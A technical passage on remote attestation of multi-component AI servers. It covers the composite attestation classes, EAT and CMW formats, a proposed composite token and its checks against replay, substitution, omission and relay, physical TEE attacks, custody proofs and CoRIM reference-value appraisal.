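Class 0 fits only older buses such as PCI and ISA, so the BMC cannot treat the example server's PCIe cards this way. Its advantage over one hash for the whole machine is that the verifier can judge each part separately. If each of the eight network cards may run any of three approved firmware releases, a verifier with a single hash would need 3⁸ = 6,561 reference values to cover the cards alone, while a verifier with separate claims would need only three.

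In Class 1, which corresponds to the router example in RFC 9334, the BMC only passes evidence on, so the remote verifier must understand every format in the machine and hold reference values for every part. In their notes on this class, Richardson and colleagues left open what binds the separate items together and whether the lead attester's key signs the whole collection, its own measurements or both.

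Class 2 moves that burden into the server. The BMC would need software to interpret a GPU's SPDM measurements and a CPU's quote, and someone would have to keep its reference values current. The remote verifier would also have to trust the BMC's appraisal. To support that trust, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the BMC's verification software and reporting the measurement in the BMC's evidence. The reference values would also need to be measured and reported, since an attacker who could add a hash to the BMC's list of approved firmware would not have to change the software.

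The B in 3B stands for background check, and the P in 3P stands for passport. In 3B, the remote verifier might send the GPU evidence to a service run by NVIDIA and the CPU evidence to one run by Intel. In 3P, the BMC contacts those services first and includes their results in the evidence it sends. Good results for every part would still not be enough, because the remote verifier also has to consider how many GPUs there are and how they are attached. Richardson and colleagues compare the machine to a car in which each wheel is a component. A car with three wheels is not trustworthy even if each wheel is sound, but a fifth wheel is acceptable if it is in the holder for the spare.

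Class 4 could apply to the example server's CPUs. A CPU may have its own attesting environment while the motherboard also has a TPM, and one of them can sign a statement that includes the other's report. Before signing, it has to check the signature on that report. Otherwise it becomes what Richardson and colleagues call a "signing fool", which signs anything it receives.

A real AI server probably belongs in Class 5. Its BMC might relay evidence from the network cards but fetch a result for each GPU from the manufacturer's service. A server that ships with a uniform arrangement can also become mixed when a technician replaces a card, so some designs have to allow for a mixture from the start.

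The class numbers are useful for comparing designs, but nobody can claim to conform to them. The last full text, from March 2026, had only placeholder letters in its security section. Richardson and colleagues had also concluded that a complete list was impossible, because components can combine in an unlimited number of ways. By the time they moved the work to the wiki in August, they had started on a set of symbols that readers could use to diagram any arrangement.

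### When a verdict becomes evidence

In Classes 2, 3B and 3P, the remote verifier appraises attestation results that other verifiers have issued. Richardson and colleagues call this stacked attestation. They distinguish it from layered attestation, which produces a single set of evidence.

Stacking simplifies the remote verifier's work. The verifier needs to understand only one format for results, instead of one for each kind of device, and it doesn't need the manufacturers' reference values. But it now has to decide which other verifiers to trust, and for which parts. For example, a valid signature from NVIDIA's service would be a good reason to accept a verdict on a GPU, but not on an Intel CPU.

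The remote verifier may also lose the ability to apply its own policy. Suppose an outside verifier approves a GPU at 9 a.m. and its result remains valid for a day. At noon, the manufacturer discloses a flaw in the GPU's firmware and withdraws the reference value. With the original evidence, the remote verifier could check the firmware hash against the updated reference values that afternoon and reject the GPU, but if it received only the morning's "pass", it would have no hash to check.

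Freshness is also harder to establish, because each verifier would normally send its own nonce. The verifier that starts the process can choose a single nonce for all of them to use. Richardson and colleagues recommend that this verifier sign the nonce so that nobody can replace it in transit. Alternatively, each verifier can keep its own nonce, but the server must then show separately that the results it passes on are recent.

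### Submodules in an attestation token

The simplest container for several parts is a token with compartments. The IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published in 2025 as RFC 9711, allows claims in JSON, a text format, or CBOR, a more compact binary one. One of the claims, called "submods", is a list of named submodules, each of which describes a subsystem. A submodule can take one of three forms:

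- A plain set of claims suits a part that has no signing key of its own. The signature on the surrounding token protects it, as in Class 0.
- A nested token suits a part that does have its own key. The part signs a complete token, and the lead attester places that token inside its own.
- A detached digest is a hash of a set of claims that travels separately.

If a GPU's token and the server's token were sent side by side, an attacker could replace the GPU's token with a good one from a GPU in another machine. Nesting the GPU's token inside the server's token puts it under the lead attester's signature, so replacing it afterwards would invalidate the signature. An attacker could still replace it before the lead attester signs.

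Submodules do not inherit claims from the token around them. If the top-level claims show that debugging is off on the server, a verifier must not assume the same of a GPU listed beneath it. The GPU's submodule has to include its own debug status. Submodules can also be nested, so a network card's submodule could contain another for the card's own BMC.

The standard defines a detached EAT bundle for sending detached claims together with their digests. The first part of the bundle is a signed token that contains at least one digest. The second part lists the detached claims under the same names as in the token. If an attacker changes the detached claims in transit, their hash will no longer match the digest in the signed token.

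None of this directly covers a device that supports only SPDM, because a nested submodule must be a token of a recognised type, and a record of SPDM messages isn't one.

### A wrapper for any format

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, RFC 9999, published by the IETF in July 2026) defines the Conceptual Message Wrapper, a container that does not depend on the format of its contents. A basic wrapper contains a label for the format, the message itself and an optional number for the kind of message. Software can use the label to pass the message to the right program without interpreting it. Wrapping adds little data. In one of the RFC's examples, it adds five bytes to a four-byte message.

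A collection holds several wrapped messages under different names, and one of those messages can be another collection. Birkholz and colleagues designed collections for composite and layered devices.

The optional number addresses a problem with the Device Assignment Token, whose recipient may be unable to tell evidence from someone's appraisal of it. The number 4 means evidence and 8 means an attestation result. One example in RFC 9999 contains evidence from two attesters and a result for a third, a combination that a Class 5 server would need to send. Software can leave the number out, so a protocol that depends on the distinction has to require it.

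The wrapper provides no security of its own. Anyone who handles an unprotected collection can remove or replace items. RFC 9999 therefore requires that items of evidence about a single machine be cryptographically bound together. The methods it permits include a signature over the whole collection, a nonce shared by all the items, and hashes that link the items. These methods differ in strength. With a shared nonce alone, an attacker could still forward the nonce to a healthy GPU in another server and include that GPU's evidence in the collection.

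### The composite token, field by field

In September 2026, two engineers from Microsoft and one from NVIDIA proposed a complete package for servers. Sun and colleagues build it from the detached EAT bundle and fix nearly every option, so a verifier never has to guess which algorithm or encoding a server chose. The proposal is a first version by individuals, and the IETF's attestation working group has not adopted it. It is meant for operators who want to check their machines and does not cover a tenant's checks on a confidential virtual machine.

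The lead attester is a chip such as the platform's root of trust. It signs a token with these fields:

- a 32-byte nonce from the verifier, new for every request;
- a permanent identifier for the lead attester;
- the address of the specification that the token follows;
- the lead attester's own measurements, which cover the root of trust and the platform firmware;
- a list with one entry per component, giving the component's name and a SHA-384 digest of its evidence;
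- optionally, a pointer to a manifest that describes the platform. The verifier may use it for a lookup but must not treat it as authoritative.

The token also includes the lead attester's certificate. The certificate itself is unsigned, but the signature covers a hash of it, which prevents an attacker from substituting another certificate for the same key.

Placing the lead attester's measurements at the top level saves work on the root-of-trust chip. If a verifier queried the chip as it would a GPU, the chip would need enough SPDM software to respond as a device, just to report on itself. In the proposed format, it only has to assemble and sign a token.

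A component's name, such as env.gpu.0, refers to a position in the operator's plan of the machine. If a technician replaces the first GPU, the new one has the same name but a different certificate. The verifier therefore has to check the names against the devices' proven identities.

The second part of the bundle contains the evidence. For an SPDM device, Sun and colleagues require the original signed measurements and the certificate chain, byte for byte. If a device issues its own token, such as a Device Assignment Token, the bundle includes the whole token. The collector may add the surrounding structure but must not translate or alter the evidence, so the device's signature stays valid.

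Sending the original bytes also lets the format support older hardware better than the Device Assignment Token does, because a verifier can apply the signature formula for the device's SPDM version. In versions 1.0 and 1.1, measurement signatures don't cover the negotiation messages, so the collector has to attach those messages separately. Attaching them doesn't authenticate them, and Sun and colleagues tell operators who need them authenticated to require version 1.2 or later. An operator who followed this advice would have to reject evidence from the network cards that NVIDIA lists under version 1.1.

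The bundle format accepts SPDM evidence and tokens from devices, but it has no place for a card that cannot sign anything. The Device Assignment Token has a section for older PCIe cards, and this format has no equivalent. An operator who wants a full inventory would have to record those cards some other way.

The design resembles Class 1, since the parts sign their own evidence and the remote verifier appraises it. The lead attester's key signs both the lead attester's measurements and the list of components, which settles the question Richardson and colleagues left open about that key. The Conceptual Message Wrapper can go around the finished bundle, but Sun and colleagues don't allow it around the evidence of a single component. If they did, the same evidence could appear in two encodings with different hashes, and the verifier might be unable to determine which encoding the digest referred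 to.

### A package of 1,682 bytes

Sun and colleagues include a complete example for a machine with one accelerator and one network card. Decoding it shows how many bytes each part takes up. Each claim's size includes its label.

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| **Signed token** | **946** |
| Lead attester's certificate | 393 |
| Signature | 96 |
| Nonce | 35 |
| Lead attester's identifier | 21 |
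| Address of the specification | 67 |
| Lead attester's measurements | 61 |
| Names and digests of the two components | 132 |
| Pointer to the platform manifest | 43 |
| Hash of the certificate, other header fields and encoding | 98 |
| **Accelerator's evidence** | **677** |
| **Network card's evidence** | **24** |
| **Structure of the bundle, including component names** | **35** |
| **Total** | **1,682** |

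In the example, the accelerator issues its own token, which has a separate certificate and signature and repeats the verifier's nonce. The network card uses SPDM, but its 24 bytes are placeholders, including eight for the signed measurements and eight for the certificate chain. The lead attester's measurement is also a dummy value, and both certificates are self-signed. The example is useful for testing whether software encodes the format correctly, but it is far smaller than a real package.

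To build this bundle, a server would go through the following steps.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, and the collector passes it to the accelerator and the network card.
2. Each component returns evidence signed over that nonce.
3. The collector puts each piece of evidence into a small structure that identifies its type, and computes the SHA-384 digest of the encoded structure.
4. The collector gives the lead attester the two names and the two digests.
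5. The lead attester adds the nonce, its identifier and its own measurements, and signs the token.
6. The collector joins the token and the two pieces of evidence into a bundle and sends it to the verifier.

If someone changed a single byte of the accelerator's evidence after step 5, the verifier would compute a different digest from the one in the signed token. The verifier also has to check the accelerator's own signature, since a matching digest shows only that the evidence is what the collector submitted.

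### What the digests save

A SHA-384 digest is 48 bytes long whatever the size of its input. In the example, the network card's evidence is 24 bytes and the accelerator's is 677, but their entries in the signed token are 63 and 65 bytes. The two-byte difference comes from the longer name "env.accel.0".

The token's size therefore depends on the number of components and very little on how much each one reports. For the example server, the 22 entries, with names such as env.gpu.0 and env.switch.0, would take about 1,400 bytes. The signed token would grow from 946 bytes to about 2,200, assuming the same short certificate.

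Putting all the evidence inside the token would make it much larger. If each of an H100's 64 measurement records were a 48-byte hash and each of its five certificates were about 400 bytes, as in the example, one GPU would supply roughly 5,000 bytes. If all 22 parts supplied that much, the token would contain about 110,000 bytes of evidence and be some 50 times larger than the version with digests. This estimate is rough because a network card may report less than a GPU and real certificates are often longer than 400 bytes.

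Most of this burden would fall on the lead attester. A root of trust is a small chip, and all 110,000 bytes would have to reach it over the server's internal links before it could sign. With digests, it receives only a short list of names and hashes. Digests don't reduce the amount of data the verifier receives, because the full evidence still arrives in the other part of the bundle. They also let the format's designers add a new kind of evidence without changing the token, since the lead attester handles every digest the same way.

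The drawback of this saving is that the lead attester signs a list without seeing the evidence behind it. The collector, which may be compromised, chooses which names and digests go on the list. If it leaves out the fifth GPU before the lead attester signs, the package is smaller but its signature is still valid.

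## How can a verifier know that the parts belong to one server and that none is missing?

Suppose that env.gpu.4, the GPU in the example server's fifth position, runs altered firmware and that the attacker also controls the collector. The attacker cannot forge a device's signature, and fresh evidence from this GPU would reveal the alteration. To pass, the attacker must keep that evidence from the verifier and still deliver a package in which every signature is valid. The attacker can try to do this in five ways.

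| Failure | What the attacker does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends evidence that the GPU signed before the alteration | The verifier's nonce in every item |
| Substitution | Sends fresh evidence from a healthy GPU in another server | A match between the device's proven identity and the expected one |
| Mislabelling | Sends the third GPU's evidence a second time, under the fifth GPU's name | The same match |
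| Omission | Leaves the fifth GPU out of the package | A signed list of expected parts |
| Relay | Keeps the GPU that belongs in the fifth position in another machine, and passes challenges to it while the altered GPU does the work | A link between the evidence and the channel that carries the work |

The composite token proposed by Sun and colleagues assumes a collector that may drop, reorder or mislabel evidence but cannot forge it. This assumption is realistic because the collector is often the BMC. Reordering has no effect, because the verifier looks up each item by name, but dropping or mislabeling evidence can do real damage.

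Sun and colleagues therefore require that the collector have no access to the lead attester's signing key, identifier or measurements. A BMC that both gathered the evidence and signed the token with its own key would not meet this requirement, but a separate root-of-trust chip, like the ones in NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, could.

### One nonce in every item

The verifier chooses one nonce for each request, and the lead attester and all the devices sign over it. The lead attester's signature alone doesn't show that the devices' evidence is fresh, because the lead attester receives only digests. If the collector gave it the digest of evidence that the fifth GPU signed last month, the token would be new and the digest would match, but the evidence would be a month old. The verifier therefore has to check for the nonce in each device's signed evidence and reject any item where it is missing or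 different.

Under this rule, an item without a nonce can never pass, so a server with a part that can't include one has to leave that part out of the package. Elsewhere, though, the draft tells the collector to use the nonce with every "nonce-capable" device, which suggests that a package might include other devices too.

A shared nonce prevents replay but none of the other attacks in the table. A healthy GPU outside the server can sign the same nonce, and one GPU can sign it twice under two different names.

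### Names, digests and identities

Sun and colleagues require the names in the signed token to be the same as the names that have evidence attached, and every digest in the token to match the evidence under the same name. If the collector removes the fifth GPU's evidence after the lead attester has signed, the token has 22 names but only 21 have evidence, so the verifier rejects the package. It also rejects evidence that has no digest in the token. If the collector leaves the GPU out before the signature, the token and the evidence have the same 21 names, and the check succeeds.

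The package does not show which device should be at env.gpu.4. To know that, the verifier needs a trusted record, such as a list of each GPU's certificate that the operator made at installation. With this record, the verifier can detect a GPU from another server, two parts with swapped names, or one GPU presented twice. Sun and colleagues concede that their format cannot detect substitution without such a record. A verifier that accepted any genuine GPU of the right model could still check for duplicate certificates, but it would not detect a healthy GPU from another server presented in place of one of this server's own.

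Swapping the names of two parts can matter even when both belong to the server. For example, if the policy tolerates old firmware on a network card that carries only management traffic, a collector could get an outdated card that carries model weights accepted by giving it the management card's name.

The record must be kept up to date, because a replacement GPU fails the check until someone updates the entry. Anyone who can edit the entries can approve any device, so the record needs its own signature. Fixed identities also reduce privacy somewhat, since anyone who sees several packages can recognise the same server and follow its parts from one machine to another. Sun and colleagues advise operators to show the packages only to authorised verifiers and to give relying parties only the result.

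### The car with three wheels

An inspector can't tell from three wheels of a car that a fourth is missing. Someone who knows how the manufacturer built the car has to supply the number. Richardson and colleagues, who used the car as an example in the March 2026 version of their taxonomy, divide the verifier's work into two jobs. "Verifier le petit" examines the evidence of one component, and "Verifier le grand" examines how the components fit together.

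For the example server, the outside knowledge is a signed list of expected parts. Sun and colleagues call this list a platform composition endorsement and leave its format to other documents, such as the IETF's CoRIM draft, which has statements for group membership. If *L* is the set of names on the list, the verifier requires *N* = *L*. A package with only seven GPUs then fails, even if nothing is wrong with those seven.

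If the list requires eight GPUs of a certain model, the verifier can detect that one is missing. If it names the eight certificates, the verifier can also detect a substitution. The list can also treat parts differently according to their role. Richardson and colleagues remark that a flat spare tyre may be a concern, but the car can still be driven. Similarly, an operator might accept a server that lacks one of its two storage network cards, but never one that lacks a GPU.

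The verifier cannot tell a crashed GPU from one that the collector is hiding, so a missing part does not necessarily mean an attack. Someone has to find out why the part is missing.

The list also can't expose a part that nobody reported. If an attacker installs a ninth network card and it goes unreported, the card is missing from the evidence, the token and the list, so all three still match. To find it, the verifier would need a trustworthy inventory of everything attached to the server's buses. The verifier has the same difficulty checking how the parts are connected. Richardson and colleagues expect the lead attester to report how each component is attached, at least when outside verifiers appraise the components. Sun and colleagues' token includes the operator's names for the parts but has no field for the connections between them.

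### Six steps of verification

Sun and colleagues list six checks that a verifier should make before issuing a result. If the lead attester in the example server is a root-of-trust chip on the BMC's board that attests on behalf of the BMC, 22 other parts remain.

1. The verifier decodes the package and confirms that it uses the required encoding and algorithms.
2. It compares the enclosed certificate with the hash of it in the signed header, follows the certificate chain to an authority that it already trusts, and checks the lead attester's signature.
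3. It compares the nonce with its own challenge, confirms which specification the token follows, and checks the lead attester's identifier and measurements.
4. It compares the two sets of names and recomputes all 22 digests.
5. It opens each of the 22 items and checks the device's signature, certificate chain and nonce.
6. It compares each device's proven identity with the identity expected under that name.

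Steps 3 and 5 detect replay, and step 6 detects substitution and mislabelling, but all six steps can miss an omission. If the collector left out the fifth GPU before the lead attester signed, every step would succeed for the 21 remaining parts, since each step checks only what is in the package. A verifier that performed only these steps would therefore accept a server with seven GPUs. The verifier compares the package with the list of expected parts after the six steps, when it also compares the devices' measurements with reference values.

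This order saves work because computing a digest takes far less effort than checking a signature, and step 5 contains most of the signatures. If every part had a chain of five certificates, as an H100 does, the verifier would check five signatures per part, four on the certificates below the root and one on the evidence, for a total of 110. An attacker could increase that number by adding invented parts and long chains to the package. Sun and colleagues recommend limiting the number of parts, the length of chains and the size of the package, and checking structure and digests first.

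### What the lead attester's signature proves

According to the draft, the signature proves "integrity and freshness of the included set". This means that nobody has changed the list of names and digests since the lead attester signed it, and that the lead attester signed it after the verifier sent the challenge. "Freshness" is a slight overstatement because it applies only to the list. Each device's own nonce has to establish the freshness of that device's evidence.

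The collector chose which devices to list and which name to give each one before the lead attester signed, so the signature does not prove that the list is complete or that each name is on the right device.

The token does not prove where a device is, either. It connects the device's identity to a logical name such as env.gpu.4, and Sun and colleagues explicitly leave out proof of the physical slot and protection against relay on the server's buses. The devices' own evidence does not fill this gap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which proposes identifying GPUs by small differences in timing, points out that NVIDIA's attestation does not address where a machine physically is.

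An attacker who steals the lead attester's key can forge the whole token, including its nonce, names, digests and measurements, but can't forge the devices' own signatures without the devices' keys. If the verifier also has a signed list of device identities, the attacker must still get the 22 listed devices to answer the challenge.

Theft of the lead attester's signing key would do the most damage to the evidence about the root of trust and the platform firmware, because only the lead attester signs it. The attacker could run altered boot firmware and report the approved hashes. The attacker could also sign tokens in the root-of-trust chip's name from anywhere, without the real chip. The verifier's remedy is to check whether the authority has revoked the key's certificate, which helps only after someone has noticed the theft.

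### Tying the evidence to the work

A signed list of identities cannot stop a relay, because the expected GPU signs the evidence while a different GPU does the work. To rule this out, the verifier needs to link the device that signed the evidence to the device that receives the data. The strongest methods start from the CPU. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running protected workloads across many servers, calls the CPU the trust anchor for attestation when a GPU runs in confidential mode.

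The **report data** is a 64-byte field that the guest fills in before the CPU signs the report. It can hold a nonce, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, describes two other uses. The guest can insert the hash of a public key for a TLS connection, which shows the other party that the connection ends inside that guest. It can also insert the hash of a longer document.

The GPU's evidence can be that document. The design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places NVIDIA's GPU report and details of the machine in the user-data field of the Intel quote. This has to mean a hash of them, since the 64 measurement records of an H100 would take up 3,072 bytes at 48 bytes each, or 48 times the size of the field. A guest that wanted all three uses at once could compute

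*D* = Hash(*n* ‖ *k* ‖ *E*)

where *n* is the nonce, *k* the public key and *E* the GPU's evidence. A SHA-512 hash would fill the field exactly.

The CPU signs whatever 64 bytes the guest supplies, so the quote proves that the guest had this GPU report but not where the report came from. Replacing the report afterwards would change *D*, so the method prevents later substitution. It prevents relay only if the guest's software took the report from the same GPU it sends work to, which the verifier has to establish from the software's measurements.

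Not every combined check shows this connection. Intel says the composite option of its verification service, Trust Authority, collects independent evidence for the CPU guest and the GPU, checks the guest evidence, and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. Positive verdicts on both pieces of independent evidence would not by themselves show that the guest uses that GPU. An IETF draft for Azure guests with NVIDIA GPUs sets the stricter goal that the CPU, the guest and the GPUs be cryptographically bound before a relying party releases anything.

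**An SPDM session that ends in the guest.** Here the channel itself provides the binding. The shared secret behind the H100's traffic keys comes from an SPDM session. Gu and colleagues found that the guest's driver sets up this session before the GPU's main control firmware starts. In an SPDM session, the device signs its part of the key exchange, so the guest can check that the GPU at the other end is the one in the evidence.

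The host can still relay the key exchange to the expected GPU in another machine, but then only that GPU can decrypt the work. The altered GPU in the server lacks the keys, so the relay only extends the connection to the expected GPU. If the host detaches the GPU halfway through a job and attaches a different one, the replacement also lacks the keys. NVIDIA's threat model includes such swaps.

This depends on an honest driver, which the verifier has to establish from the CPU's evidence because the GPU's does not cover it.

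The session also covers only part of the server. It excludes the switches, the network cards and the BMC, and it may not include every GPU. In one mode that NVIDIA documents for its Hopper GPUs, each guest gets a single GPU, and several guests can share a server. The example server could then have eight guests with eight separate sessions, none of which would show that the eight GPUs are in the same machine. A verifier could check whether they are by comparing the CPU identifiers in the guests' evidence.

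The **TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP)** comes from PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard. Trusted code on the CPU's side opens an SPDM session with the device and sets up encryption on the PCIe link. The device then locks its configuration. The guest examines the device's evidence and the report on its locked interface, and the device can read and write the guest's private memory only if the guest accepts it. If someone later changes the locked configuration, the device leaves its running state and the guest has to start again. The Device Assignment Token in Poirier and colleagues' IETF draft is a format for the evidence the guest uses to decide whether to accept the device.

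Without TDISP, a GPU cannot access the guest's private memory directly. The driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area outside that memory, called a bounce buffer, where the GPU reads it. TDISP removes the need for this buffer and makes the device's configuration part of the decision. It was not available on the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested, and Sun and colleagues leave it out of their format.

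| Method | Replay | Substitution | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nonce | Prevents it | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |
| Shared nonce and signed list of identities | Prevents it | Prevents it | Does not prevent it |
| Nonce and hash of GPU evidence in the CPU's report data | Prevents it | Prevents it once the CPU has signed | Prevents it only if the guest's software took the evidence from its own GPU |
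| SPDM session ending in the guest | Prevents it through new keys for each session | Prevents it if the guest checks the GPU's identity | Prevents it for that GPU |
| TDISP | Prevents it through a new session and lock | Prevents it if the guest checks the device's identity | Prevents it for that device |

None of the five methods proves that a device is in a particular slot, room or country. A session guarantees that the work goes to the GPU that signed the evidence, wherever that GPU is.

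### Physical attacks on the CPU's evidence

The last three methods in the table all rely on the CPU to attest the guest. In 2025, researchers published several attacks on this attestation that require physical access to the server's memory hardware. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected third-generation Xeon servers with the older DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail attack, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the work to DDR5 memory and to fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors, which are found in recent AI servers. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

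The researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's status check reported as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a quote for a guest that does not exist, with any measurement and any 64 bytes of report data. Those bytes can be the hash of a genuine report from a genuine GPU. The nonce and hash would match and the GPU's signature would be valid, but the attacker would control the software talking to the GPU. An SPDM session would not prevent this, because it would terminate in that software. The researchers ran GPU work outside the protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

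An attacker who has the CPU's key can therefore defeat the binding between CPU and GPU without compromising the GPU. AMD's attestation keys are not exposed in main memory in the same way, although TEE.fail also weakened the confidentiality of AMD guests. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the root attestation secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors was extracted using only software, without physical access. Since AMD derives its version-specific keys from secrets of this kind, a verifier could no longer rely on the version numbers in that processor's reports.

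Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail in October 2025. Intel wrote that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations.

Intel's and AMD's answers are consistent with what the two companies had already excluded, but they are hard to reconcile with how others describe the protection. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model, which NVIDIA inherited from the CPU manufacturers, in which the adversary may have physical access to the host and may read its memory. Georgia Tech's page on the attack likewise presents these technologies as a promise to users who send data to servers they do not control. A tenant who believed either description would have expected more protection than Intel and AMD now say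 they offer.

### Proving who holds the machine

If physical access to a server can make its evidence unreliable, a verifier has a reason to ask who has that access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that people often confuse protected execution, proof of which software is running, and a verifiable statement about who has custody of the hardware. Ordinary attestation covers the first two but not custody.

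*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to add the third. The organisation that runs a server reads the CPU's unique identifier from the manufacturer's signed data and issues its own certificate for that identifier. A verifier first checks the CPU's evidence as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organisation's certificate. An attacker could copy the public certificate but could not make it match a CPU on the attacker's own premises. Stealing a key from that CPU wouldn't help either, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that CPU.

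This applies the identity match from step 6 to the CPU. Sakurai chose the CPU's identifier over its attestation key because the key changes with each security update, which would force the organisation to reissue its certificates. The organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for the manufacturer.

Other schemes have the same aim but a narrower reach or more machinery:

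- AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud providers, so that a report shows which provider runs the machine. This works only for AMD processors, and AMD intends it for cloud providers.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement about a machine's identifier, much as Sakurai proposes, but only for Intel processors.
- Data Center Execution Assurance ties the guest to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It adds the TPM to the things the verifier has to trust.

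Sakurai's prototype added about 5 milliseconds to the check of an Intel quote, compared with roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM quote in the TPM-based scheme. Half a second would hardly matter to a tenant who checks a server once before releasing a key, so the stronger argument for Sakurai's design is that it avoids an extra root of trust. The Arm tests ran on an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

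A certificate of this kind is only as reliable as the organisation's physical security and staff. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so the scheme gives no protection when the organisation itself is the suspect. The scheme also covers only the CPU. A certified CPU in a guarded building could still have the wrong GPU attached to it, so the verifier would also need the GPUs' identities on the signed list.

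## How is the evidence compared with reference values and endorsements?

A verifier compares the evidence with reference values and endorsements to determine whether the reported firmware is acceptable. Establishing that all the evidence came from one server may not be enough to determine this.

*Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) sorts the verifier's inputs into actual state and reference state. The draft updates RFC 9334, and the IETF's steering group has approved it for publication. Actual state describes one machine at one moment, so each claim has a single value, such as the hash of the firmware a GPU is running. Reference state describes the states that are acceptable for a machine, so each claim can have several values, such as the hashes of five firmware versions that the GPU's maker has approved.

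Evidence and endorsements come from different parties, but both describe actual state. Reference values describe reference state, so a verifier can't simply add them to its list of facts about the GPU. A list of five approved hashes, for example, doesn't show that the GPU runs any of them.

### The manifest

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a format for reference values and endorsements. It also describes a reference verifier, a model procedure recommended to anyone writing software for the format. Revision 12, from November 2026, runs to about 160 pages and is in last call, the final round of comments in the attestation working group. The only software it lists, a set of libraries from the Linux Foundation's Veraison project, is at the alpha stage and follows revision 6.

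A CoRIM is a file that a supplier normally signs. It consists mostly of short statements called triples, each with a subject, an object and an implied relation. In "GPU model G should have firmware 7b21", the subject is the GPU model, the object is the firmware hash 7b21, and the relation is "should have". The file can have a validity period. It can also name a profile, which is a set of extra rules for one kind of device. A verifier that doesn't recognise the profile must reject the whole file.

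### Claims and the authority behind them

The verifier can't compare a supplier's file directly with a record of SPDM messages. It first translates both into a common record, the environment-claim tuple. For measurements and endorsements, this record has four main fields:

- The environment identifies the part by its class (such as a model), its instance (such as a serial number or key), its group, or a combination of these. The class can include an index to tell apart several network cards in one chassis.
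- The claims are the hashes, version numbers, flags and other values that describe the part. For an SPDM device, each claim can keep the number of its measurement block.
- The authority is the party that makes the claim, represented by its key or certificate.
- The type shows whether the tuple came from evidence, a reference value or an endorsement.

The verifier adds each tuple it accepts to an appraisal claims set, without overwriting earlier entries. If a GPU reports a hash and its maker approves that hash, the set contains the hash twice, once under the GPU's authority and once under the maker's.

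Most additions to the set depend on a match between a condition *C* in a supplier's statement and an entry *A* in the set. *C* matches *A* if, for every attribute *p* in *C*, *A* has *p* and the value *A*(*p*) satisfies *C*(*p*). For most attributes, "satisfies" means "equals", but *C*(*p*) can also be a range or a minimum. The verifier ignores any attributes that only *A* has. A reference value that specifies only a GPU model therefore applies to all eight GPUs of that model, whatever their serial numbers.

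Missing information prevents a match. If a condition requires debug mode to be off and the evidence omits debug mode, the verifier must not assume that it is off. Hashes match only if the two sides have at least one algorithm in common and the values agree for every algorithm they share. Checking every shared algorithm stops an attacker from relying on the weakest one. If a supplier published only SHA-256 hashes for a device that reports SHA-384, there would be no match, even for genuine firmware.

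### The phases of an appraisal

1. The verifier validates and translates its inputs. It checks the signatures on the evidence and the manifests, and discards any manifest that is out of date, revoked or from an unauthorised source. It accepts no further inputs until the appraisal is over.
2. It adds the evidence to the claims set, under the authority of the devices that signed it. Valid evidence needs no other condition.
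3. It takes each reference value and looks for matching evidence. If it finds some, it adds a copy of the matching claims under the supplier's authority. Birkholz and colleagues call this corroboration. If it finds none, it adds nothing.
4. It adds the endorsements whose conditions hold. One endorsement can satisfy the condition of another, so the verifier must either sort the statements first or repeat the process until nothing more changes.
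5. It hands the finished set to the policy, which decides what the claims mean for the server.

Birkholz and colleagues leave the translation of evidence in phase 1 to other documents. An IETF draft by D'Amato and others (2025) gives rules for translating DICE certificates and SPDM measurement blocks. Devices that follow a profile from the Open Compute Project send their evidence over SPDM in structures that CoRIM and a related DICE format already define, which should leave the verifier less to translate.

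### Seven kinds of statement

The examples below involve a CPU (unit 11), a GPU of model G (unit 22) and a network card of model N (unit 33).

| Statement | Example | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | GPU maker: model G should have firmware 7b21 | Repeats the GPU's matching claim under the maker's authority |
| Endorsed value | Card maker: model N keeps its signing key in hardware | Adds the claim if the set contains a card of that model |
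| Conditional endorsement | Testing lab: if model G has firmware 7b21, certificate 17 applies | Adds the certificate if the condition holds |
| Device identity key | GPU maker: unit 22 holds identity key K1 | Checks the key and adds it if it is valid |
| Attestation key | GPU maker: unit 22 holds key K2 for signing evidence | Checks the key and adds it if it is valid |
| Domain membership | Server builder: the server consists of units 11, 22 and 33 | Adds the statement if the set contains all three |
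| Trust dependency | Server builder: trust in unit 22 depends on unit 11 | Adds the statement if both belong to the server |

Other statements link a part to a separate software manifest, and a variant of the conditional endorsement covers a series of firmware versions.

Every verifier must support the first three kinds in the table. Support for the others is recommended, although a profile can make it compulsory. This is awkward for composite machines, because a verifier could conform to the specification and still ignore domain membership, the statement that can reveal a missing GPU.

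Reference values may cover several measurements at once. If a GPU maker puts a firmware hash and a settings hash in one statement, the GPU has to match both. If the maker puts them in separate statements, the verifier can check each one separately, so a GPU with new firmware and old settings might pass both checks even if the maker never tested that combination.

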